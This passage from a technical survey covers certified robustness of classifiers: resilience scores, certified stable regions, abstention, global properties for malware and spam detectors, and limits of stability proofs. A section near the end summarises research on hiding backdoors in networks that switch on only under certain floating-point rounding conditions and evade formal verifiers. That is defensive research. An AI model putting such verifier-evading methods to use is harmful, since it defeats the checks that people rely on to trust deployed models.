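Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter measure. They choose a neighbourhood N(x) around each test input x, such as all points where every feature is within ε of its value in x. A classifier is *resilient* at x if it is robust at x, which requires labelling x correctly, and the whole of N(x) lies inside the stable set.

The one-feature spam filter from earlier has its threshold at 10. If an attacker can change x by up to 1, the filter's stable set is (−∞, 9] together with (11, ∞). With ε = 0.5, a legitimate message at 8.8 is robust but not resilient, because its neighbourhood extends to 9.3, which is outside the stable set. A message at 8.5 is resilient, since its neighbourhood ends at 9.

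In the two-feature illustration, where ε is also 0.5, both test sets have a resilience of 0.4. The first set's resilience therefore indicates the same vulnerability as the second set's robustness.

If the attacker can raise and lower every feature at least a little, a classifier that is resilient at x gives every point z in N(x) the same label as x. This is because we can get from x to z by changing one feature at a time, in steps small enough for the attacker to make, without leaving N(x). The classifier is stable at every point along the way, so the label never changes. If that label is also correct for z, the classifier is robust at z. The resilience of a test set is therefore a lower bound on the robustness of every test set made by replacing its inputs with neighbours that have the same true labels.

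### Two lower bounds from one region

The exact stable set is usually out of reach, but a certified stable region C is enough for lower bounds on both measures:

- *Certified robustness* is the share of test inputs x that the classifier labels correctly and that lie in C.
- *Certified resilience* is the share of test inputs x that the classifier labels correctly and whose whole neighbourhood N(x) lies in C.

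Both are safe because C contains only stable points. An input in C with the correct label must be robust, and if N(x) is also in C, the input must be resilient. Certified resilience never exceeds true resilience, which never exceeds robustness, which never exceeds accuracy.

The second bound is almost as easy to compute as the first. The analysis stores the possibly unstable inputs as a list of boxes, and N(x) is a box too. Two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap on every feature, so we compare N(x) with each box on the list and certify x if N(x) overlaps none of them.

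For the attackers in these experiments, an ordinary verifier can also prove resilience without a map of the stable region. If the attacker can change any one feature by up to δ, the points they can reach from N(x) form d boxes, one per feature. In each box, that feature is within ε + δ of its value in x and the others are within ε. The classifier is resilient at x exactly when it gives the correct label throughout all d boxes, and a verifier such as Silva already analyses boxes. This takes eight checks per input for Diabetes and 48 for Sensorless. The map is more useful when there are many test sets, or when new inputs keep arriving after deployment.

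### Robust scores that do not survive

In the main experiments, Calzavara and colleagues computed certified resilience for 48 models, again with an attacker who could change one feature. To see whether the low scores were real, they also built the worst test set they could from the 100 resampled versions, choosing for each record a version on which the classifier was not robust, if there was one. They then measured robustness on this set with an exact verifier.

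| Dataset and model | Robustness | Robustness on the worst set | Certified resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensorless, one ordinary tree of depth 5 | 0.933 | 0.401 | 0.399 |
| Sensorless, one TREANT tree of depth 5 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Sensorless, nine ordinary trees | 0.992 | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Cod-RNA, one ordinary tree of depth 5 | 0.433 | 0.334 | 0.330 |
| Breast Cancer, one TREANT tree of depth 5 | 0.941 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
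| Breast Cancer, seven ordinary trees | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.881 |
| Diabetes, nine TREANT trees | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.688 |

The first row has the largest gap. The attacker could change one Sensorless feature by 0.20, and the tree withstood this on 93% of the test records. But for more than half of the records, shifting each feature by at most 0.03 before the attack was enough to make the tree fail.

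The worst set also gives an upper bound on true resilience, because a resilient input has no neighbour on which the classifier fails, as long as the neighbour keeps its label. The true resilience of the first tree must therefore be between 0.399 and 0.401, a difference of about four records in 2,100. Nearly all of its gap comes from failures that the exact verifier confirmed rather than from imprecision in the analysis.

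The two measures can also rank models differently. On Sensorless, the ordinary tree of depth 5 has much higher robustness than the TREANT tree of the same depth (0.933 against 0.501) but lower certified resilience (0.399 against 0.501).

For most models, robustness on the worst set was closer to certified resilience than to the original robustness. The exceptions were ordinary forests on the two smallest datasets. For seven ordinary trees on Breast Cancer, the resampling did not lower robustness, so the gap of 0.045, or about six records, remains unexplained. The analysis may have been too cautious, or 100 random neighbours may have been too few to find the weak points in ten dimensions.

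Weak points were easy to find elsewhere. With fewer than 20 of the resampled versions, robustness on the worst set fell by about 0.05 for a Sensorless forest and 0.04 for a Cod-RNA forest, even though the researchers added the versions with the highest robustness first.

### Answering only inside the region

A certified region can also determine when a classifier answers. Calzavara and colleagues define a new classifier that returns the original label if the input is in C and declines to answer otherwise. This adds to an existing model the kind of "no answer" label that Leino and colleagues trained their networks to use.

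No permitted change can turn one answer of the new classifier into a different one. Suppose it answers x, and an attacker changes x to z:

1. Since the new classifier answers x, x is in C, so the original classifier is stable at x and gives z the same label as x.
2. If z is also in C, the new classifier gives z that label.
3. If z is not in C, the new classifier declines.

A classifier that declined every input would satisfy this guarantee, so the operator also needs to know how often the classifier answers and how often it is right. Certified robustness reflects both because it counts an unaltered test input only if the classifier answers it correctly.

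The guarantee is weaker when the attacker can move a feature in only one direction. Suppose spammers can lower the percentage of sales words by up to 1 point but never raise it. The stable set is then (−∞, 10] together with (11, ∞). The new filter declines to classify a spam message at 10.6, so the message might go to a human reviewer. If the spammer lowers the percentage to 9.8, the filter answers "legitimate". The guarantee only rules out changing one answer into another, so it doesn't prevent the spammer from turning a refusal into a wrong answer.

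This cannot happen if the attacker can move features equally far in both directions. If x can become z, then z can become x, so stability at z means that the original classifier gives both the same label. For one-way attackers, we run the analysis backwards. If the attacker can add any amount from L to H, we analyse changes from −H to −L. The region then contains the inputs whose possible origins all have the same label. The filter would answer for values up to 9 and above 10, so it would decline the altered message at 9.8.

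### Forcing a refusal

An attacker who cannot change a classifier's answer may still be able to make it decline to answer. In the earlier filter example, x can change by up to 1 in either direction, and C is (−∞, 9] together with (11, ∞). The new filter correctly labels a spam message at 11.4, but the spammer can lower it to 10.4, where the filter declines. To prevent this, the whole perturbation set A(x) has to lie in C, which happens only when x ≤ 8 or x > 12. The inputs where an attacker cannot force a refusal are therefore what remains of C after shrinking by the perturbation set a second time.

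Calzavara and colleagues say that certified robustness measures the robustness of the new classifier. That is correct only if a refusal counts as a successful defence. For example, if four correctly labelled test messages are at 4, 8.5, 11.4 and 15, all four are in C, so certified robustness is 1.0. If a refusal counts as a failure, only the messages at 4 and 15 pass, and the score drops to 0.5. The original filter, which always returns a label, is robust on all four.

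Which score is appropriate depends on what happens to the declined inputs. If the mail server delivers them, the spammer at 11.4 has succeeded. If a person reads them, the spammer has only added to that person's work. That work can grow quickly, though. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz warn in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021) that attackers can deliberately trigger refusals until the fallback, here the human reader, has to handle most of the load.

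Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows how much easier the lenient score is to achieve. Suppose a classifier passes the lenient test for changes of up to ε, meaning it labels x correctly and either declines or correctly labels every altered version. We can turn it into a classifier that passes the strict test for changes of up to ε/2. Whenever the original classifier declines an input z, the new one searches within ε/2 of z for an input that the original does answer, and copies that answer. If z is within ε/2 of x, the search succeeds because x itself is in range. Any other input it finds is within ε of x, so the original's answer there is correct too.

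The search is usually far too slow to run, but it gives a fair way to compare scores. A lenient score at ε is about as strong a claim as a strict score at ε/2. Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published methods for detecting altered inputs and found that the claimed scores of 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

The factor of two also helps the operator. If the attacker can change x by up to 1, the operator only needs to certify the filter against changes of up to 0.5. The filter then answers when x is at most 9.5 or above 10.5, so any two inputs with different answers are more than 1 apart. This halves the band where it declines, with the same guarantee against changed answers. The proof uses the point halfway between the original and altered inputs, as it did for the networks of Leino and colleagues.

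### Properties that hold for every input

A different approach is to train a classifier so that a chosen property holds over the entire input space. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, did this for three security tasks: detecting web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers, spam accounts on Twitter, and spam links on Twitter. They argue mainly that attackers change their behaviour, so new inputs may look nothing like the test set.

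They chose the properties based on what attackers can change cheaply. They collected 6,125 sale offers from an underground forum to estimate the cost of changing Twitter accounts. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for accounts listed with longer names. They therefore treated name length as cheap to change only among names of five or more characters.

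Three of their five properties are closest to the stability of a label:

- *Monotonicity.* Raising a chosen feature never lowers the suspicion score. An attacker who can only add to such features can never make a malicious input look harmless.
- *Stability.* Changing one cheap feature to any value changes the score by at most a constant c.
- *High confidence.* If the classifier rates an input as malicious with at least 98% confidence, changing one cheap feature to any value cannot make the label harmless.

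The "stability" property limits how much the score can change, but it does not guarantee a stable label. An input counts as malicious if its score is at least 0, and for the Twitter tasks the allowed change, c, was 8. A score of 5 could therefore drop to −3 and change the label without violating the property. The high-confidence property does protect the label, but only when that label is malicious. The inputs above its 98% threshold form a certified stable region, much like those from the margin rule.

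Training alternates between a solver and a learning step. The solver looks for two inputs that violate a property, such as a web page that gets a lower suspicion score when it runs three background processes instead of one. The learning step adds a constraint that rules out this violation, then adjusts the classifier. The two steps repeat until the solver proves that no violation exists. The procedure can fail to find a classifier, but it succeeded for all 15 models that Chen and colleagues trained.

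The table compares some of these models with ordinary boosted trees. The training times are medians over all the models for a task, and ordinary training took about a minute.

| Task | Properties enforced | Malicious inputs caught | False alarms | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mining pages | Four at once | 100%, unchanged | 0.3% to 3.2% | 25 minutes |
| Spam accounts | Five at once | 87.0% to 81.6% | 2.3% to 2.4% | 29 hours |
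| Spam links | High confidence | 99.0% to 97.6% | 1.5% to 5.4% | 3 days |

The loss of accuracy was modest for the accounts, but false alarms rose about tenfold for mining pages and more than tripled for spam links. The models were also small, built in at most ten rounds of boosting with trees of depth 5 or less.

### Is whole-space stability too strict?

Calzavara and colleagues object that requiring stability over the whole input space rules out every feature the attacker can change. For labels, this is nearly true. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same point about small changes. A network that uses more than one label can be stable everywhere only if the labels are separated by a strip at least as wide as the permitted change, in which both labels are acceptable, and only very artificial functions have such strips.

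The objection is weaker against the properties that Chen and colleagues enforced, which let the classifier use cheap features as long as they do not decide a confident prediction. Cheap features remained very useful even though the guarantee covered every possible input. The high-confidence model for spam links caught 97.6% of the malicious links, while a tree ensemble of the same size that used only expensive features caught 79.9%.

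Calzavara and colleagues also note that none of the existing models in that study, ordinary or robustly trained, could be shown to have the stability property. Whole-space verification would therefore reject nearly every classifier already in use, without identifying where each one is safe. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of robustness over the whole space, so passing under one definition may also be weak evidence of passing under another.

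More recent work on tree ensembles has met a similar problem. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) checks existing models for any pair of inputs that differ only in chosen features but get different labels. Naik and colleagues respond that a single pair is not necessarily informative about the model, so they count sensitive regions instead. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pairs such checks find are often far from the training data, and it restricts the search to realistic inputs. Resilience is a similar compromise because it requires stability only near observed inputs.

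### What resilience still depends on

Because of this compromise, resilience, like robustness, depends on the test set. Calzavara and colleagues did not discuss this when they introduced the measure in the first version of their paper. In the journal version, they acknowledge the dependence but argue that it is much weaker than for robustness. They add that depending on data is not a fault in itself, since measuring a classifier's accuracy also requires a good test set.

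The second part of the reply is right, because any score that includes correctness needs labelled examples. The first part is only partly right, because resilience also changes abruptly at a threshold, though a different one. With ε = 0.5, the spam filter is resilient at every legitimate message up to 8.5. A test set with all its messages at 8.4 therefore has a resilience of 1, and one with all its messages at 8.6 has a resilience of 0, although the filter is robust on both. So resilience can vary between similar test sets as much as robustness does. Its advantage is that a resilience of 0.9 guarantees a robustness of at least 0.9 on every neighbouring test set, while a robustness of 0.9 guarantees nothing about them.

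The reply also does not help with choosing ε. If ε is 0, resilience is the same as robustness, and if ε is large enough, no classifier with a reachable decision boundary is resilient anywhere. In the main experiments, ε was 0.01 for Diabetes and Cod-RNA, 0.03 for Sensorless and 0.05 for Breast Cancer. The Sensorless tree shows that a difference of a few hundredths can matter a lot. A single resilience score is hard to interpret unless there is a reason for its ε, such as the known error of a measuring instrument. Otherwise, it is better to report the score for a range of ε values. Calzavara and colleagues did this for nine TREANT trees on Diabetes, where certified resilience fell as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05 but stayed within 0.02 of robustness on the worst set.

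Against an L∞ attacker, ε simply adds to δ, so an operator who is unsure about both numbers only has to justify their sum.

Chen and colleagues' argument about attackers who change their behaviour holds for any choice of ε. New malware can be far from every file in last year's test set, so the robustness and resilience measured on that set may not apply to it. The certified region still applies, because the analysis never used the test set. An operator can check whether each new file falls inside the region, and can track the share that do without knowing their true labels. If that share starts to fall, the old scores are probably out of date.

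## What a proof of stability leaves unproved

A stability certificate covers only the changes that its threat model allows. If real attackers can make other changes, the proof is still correct, but it does not protect the system against those changes.

### Attacks outside the perturbation set

Many threat models come from image recognition, where attackers keep changes small so that people won't notice them. But Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that malware victims never look at the contents of a file, so an attacker can change it as much as they like, provided that the malware still works.

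A single edit can also change several features together. Suppose a detector counts calls to CreateFile and CreateFileEx, two interchangeable system functions. Replacing a call to CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx lowers the first count by 1 and raises the second by 1. Some combinations of feature values are also impossible. A detector of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, might use the number of connections, the number of bytes and the bytes per connection, and changing one of these always changes at least one other.

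A box does not account for links between features. This is safe as long as the box contains every input the attacker can produce, but the guarantee does not cover attacks outside it.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of this mismatch on training. They used AIMED, a tool that edits real malware files and runs them to check that they still work, to attack a random forest that detects Windows malware. The forest caught 76.25% of the edited files. Retraining it on 1,500 examples from PGD, a standard attack that changes the features directly, raised this only to 76.83%, and using four times as many examples did not help. Retraining it on 1,500 files from AIMED raised it to 95.24%.

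AIMED had moved the features much further than PGD, and in different directions. The experiment involved no proofs, but a certificate that covers only small feature changes would miss the same files.

On one botnet detection dataset, a neural network caught none of the botnet traffic altered by a realistic attack. After training on examples from the PGD attack, it caught all of this traffic, even though none of the training examples PGD produced could occur in real traffic. Both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

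Realistic attacks are also slow to run. AIMED took about 45 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.002 seconds, which helps explain why researchers so often use simpler attacks such as PGD.

### Describing the attacker more accurately

*TREANT*'s rewriting rules can express conditions that the simpler cost-and-budget model cannot. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* gives an example with two rules and a budget of 10:

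- If feature 1 is between 0 and 10, the attacker can lower it by up to 1 for 5 units.
- If feature 2 is between 5 and 10, the attacker can raise it by up to 1 for 4 units.

The paper's tool, TreeCert, analyses the attacker's program once and reuses the result for every test input. On cases small enough for an exact calculation, it overestimated the error rate under attack by at most 0.02.

*Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues) sets a separate limit on how far each feature can change in each direction. Suppose a classifier changes its label at 0.5, inputs range from 0 to 1, and x is 0.3. With equal limits in both directions, the largest interval with a constant label is [0.1, 0.5]. With unequal limits, it is [0, 0.5]. Their tool, Amoeba, searches for a large box with unequal limits around each input. The operator still has to work out whether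 real attacks stay inside that box.

Gimenez and colleagues define robustness using a list of transformations that an attacker can apply to a program, with no size limits. A detector is robust if no sequence of these transformations can change its answer from "malicious" to "harmless". Monotonicity, which Chen and colleagues also used, guarantees this if no transformation can lower a feature's value, because the suspicion score then never falls.

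The 40 chosen features are hard to lower without the malware's source code. They include the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. The guarantee covers only the listed transformations, so it no longer applies if an attacker who has the source code removes imported functions.

Randomized smoothing can also certify malware detectors, but the guarantee again covers only changes of limited size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), certified accuracy falls as the attacker inserts more content, and it reaches 0 when the insertion is as large as the original file. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) combine smoothing with removing features to counter malware that rewrites its own code.

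### When the stable label is wrong

A classifier can also be too stable. If someone alters an image of a 3 until it shows a 5, the classifier should change its answer, but one that is provably stable against that alteration will not. Researchers call the altered image an invariance-based adversarial example. A stability analysis cannot detect this error, because it does not use the true labels of the altered inputs.

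In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found altered images whose correct label had changed while a certified network's prediction had not. The network was certified to keep predicting the correct original label for at least 87% of the MNIST test images, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

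For each of 100 test images, a program found a similar training image of a different digit and used it to alter the original within that limit. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labeled the altered images. For 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

The network still gave 96% of the automated images their original label, as we would expect from the certificate. But its labels matched the human labels on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the 87% figure was based on the assumption that no permitted change could turn one digit into another.

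A limit of 0.4 is very large. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier would have to give the same label to every image at which it was stable. But the problem also appeared at smaller limits. Among successful alterations of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people's labels on 33%, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none.

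Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to distance measures that do not match what people see. An ideal measure would always place images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. But anyone with such a measure could label a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so building the measure is as hard as solving the classification problem.

The training data can also lead to excessive stability. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and it remains predictive when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. A network can therefore do well on the test set by relying on a feature that has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

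Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues had more success in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) by training on both kinds of adversarial example at once. They asked people to label the altered training images because the automatic labels were often wrong.

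| Training | Unaltered images | Changes that keep the digit | Changes that alter the digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Against changes that keep the digit | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The figures are accuracies, and those for altered images come from only 100 images of each kind. Training on both gave a compromise between the two kinds of error, but no certificate for either.

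A classifier can also be too stable at the smaller limits common in research on photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. From a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that about 10% of the resulting images no longer fitted their original labels. A network with a perfect robustness score on this test would therefore misclassify those images.

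*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) checked whether unstable predictions by tree ensembles were justified. A verifier found 258 cases of instability around 2,200 test inputs. In 35, nearby training records had different labels, so a change of prediction was reasonable. In 137, all the nearby records had the same label, and the other 86 were inconclusive.

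Chandra and colleagues propose looking instead for *glitches*, where a prediction changes and then changes back as one feature rises slightly. A model has a glitch if it rejects an applicant with a grade of 8.6 or 8.7 but accepts the same applicant with 8.65. A single change at a cut-off grade is not a glitch, so having a decision boundary does not count against a classifier.

Excessive stability is less of a problem in malware detection if the threat model contains only transformations that preserve a program's behaviour. A malicious file then stays malicious under every transformation in the model, so the detector's prediction should not change.

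### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Many proofs treat a classifier's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, while the 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

Voting forests largely avoid rounding errors because they only compare features with stored thresholds and count whole votes. The analysis still has to calculate the edges of its boxes, so a sound program should round them in the attacker's favour. Boosted ensembles and neural networks are more prone to rounding errors because they add up many fractional numbers.

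*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding can make a verifier's robustness claims false. The paper presents a way to search for inputs that disprove such claims and a way to build networks that mislead a verifier.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) gave a digit classifier hidden backdoors that switched on only under certain rounding conditions. One used a sum like the example above to detect the number format. The network's accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit format and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another detected the order of additions. On one graphics processor, changing the number of images processed together from 1 to 10 raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

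All eight verifiers tested, including β-CROWN (part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN), missed the number-format backdoor and the hardest of three backdoors based on the order of additions. That addition-order backdoor never switched on in the environments tried, however. An earlier attack, which targets numerical errors in the verifier's own optimisation solver, succeeded against three of the eight. Exact methods for tree ensembles often use the same kind of solver.

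These attacks require control over the network's weights, so they mainly threaten people who use a model from an untrusted supplier. Szász and colleagues note that interval bounds are sound if the verifier follows the deployed program's exact number format, rounding rules and order of additions. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every order, which they suspect is NP-hard. Fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, may be easier to verify.

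Even a formally verified certifier can issue false certificates if its proof assumes that the network computes exactly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested one such certifier, which Tobler and colleagues had proved sound. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search around ordinary test images found none at the usual radii.

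He then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. The two steps almost cancel out in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

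Murray's solution adds an allowance for rounding to the margin rule:

margin(x) > L × ε + rounding allowance.

The allowance for rounding error must cover x and every point within ε of it. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier is a separate Python program that has not been verified this way. The certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejected all the false certificates Murray had found. The allowance eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of them.

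### What stability costs in size and accuracy

A stable classifier may need to be much larger than an unstable one. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, proved a result of this kind for classifiers with two labels. They define the stability S of a classifier as the average straight-line distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. Suppose there are n training examples with d features each, and the classifier has about p parameters, with p at least n. Under the assumptions below, with high probability,

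S < the larger of (3K/ε) × √(cp/(nd)) and √((8c/d) × log(6K/ε)).

K is a fixed constant, and c describes how the data are spread out. When p is close to n, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so S must be small when there are many features. To keep S from shrinking as d grows, p must be roughly proportional to n × d. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, that product is about 47 million. This figure is only a rough guide, because the theorem does not give a value for K, and the images may vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways.

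The theorem has three main assumptions:

- *The data are concentrated.* Any function that changes slowly across the input space must have nearly the same value for almost all inputs. This holds for Gaussian data, for example, but may not hold for real datasets.
- *The set of possible classifiers is finite.* A second version covers infinite sets, but it requires scores that change gradually with both the inputs and the parameters. That version limits the average of margin/L, which is the radius from the margin rule.
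- *The classifier fits noise.* Even the best available classifier must make some errors on new data, and the trained classifier's error on its training data must be lower than that minimum by at least ε.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem does not rule out small, stable classifiers. A spam filter that labels everything legitimate needs no parameters and is completely stable, but the theorem does not cover it because it does not fit the training data. A small tree that accepts some training errors may also fall outside the theorem. The factor d is much smaller for the 2022 tree datasets, which have 8 to 48 features.

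In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks were more stable, up to a plateau. They measured stability with attacks, which can miss the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, so the true distance to that input may be shorter than measured. The theorem shows only that size is necessary for stability, and whether it is enough, given suitable training, remains open.

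Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger networks and more training data improve robustness only slowly. Ordinary networks classify almost 100% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the most robust network in their study, trained on 300 million synthetic images, withstood a standard set of attacks on only 74% of test images. They estimated that matching human performance, about 90%, with current methods would take 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

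Making a classifier resistant to attack can reduce its accuracy much less on security data. When Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained their malware detector on AIMED's files, its accuracy on unaltered files rose from 90.6% to 91.2%. For botnets, however, training on the realistic attack reduced detection quality by about one percentage point on one dataset and eight on another.

Gimenez and colleagues measured how much several defences reduce the detection quality of malware detectors. They ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malware files that each detector had caught. The table shows how many of these files the detector still caught under all eight attacks. Detection quality is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features.

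| Features | Classifier | Detection quality | Files still caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| EMBER, without features that known attacks can lower | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| 40 chosen features | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Boosted trees whose score never falls when a feature rises | 76.2% | 100% |

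Removing the features that known attacks can lower made the random forest withstand every attack in the test and reduced its detection quality by one percentage point. But that forest has no proof of robustness, and a new attack might succeed. Only the model in the last row has a guarantee that covers every sequence of the listed transformations. With the same 40 features, boosted trees without the guarantee had a detection quality of 92.3% and withstood the attacks on 99% of the files. Adding the guarantee reduced detection quality to 76.2%.
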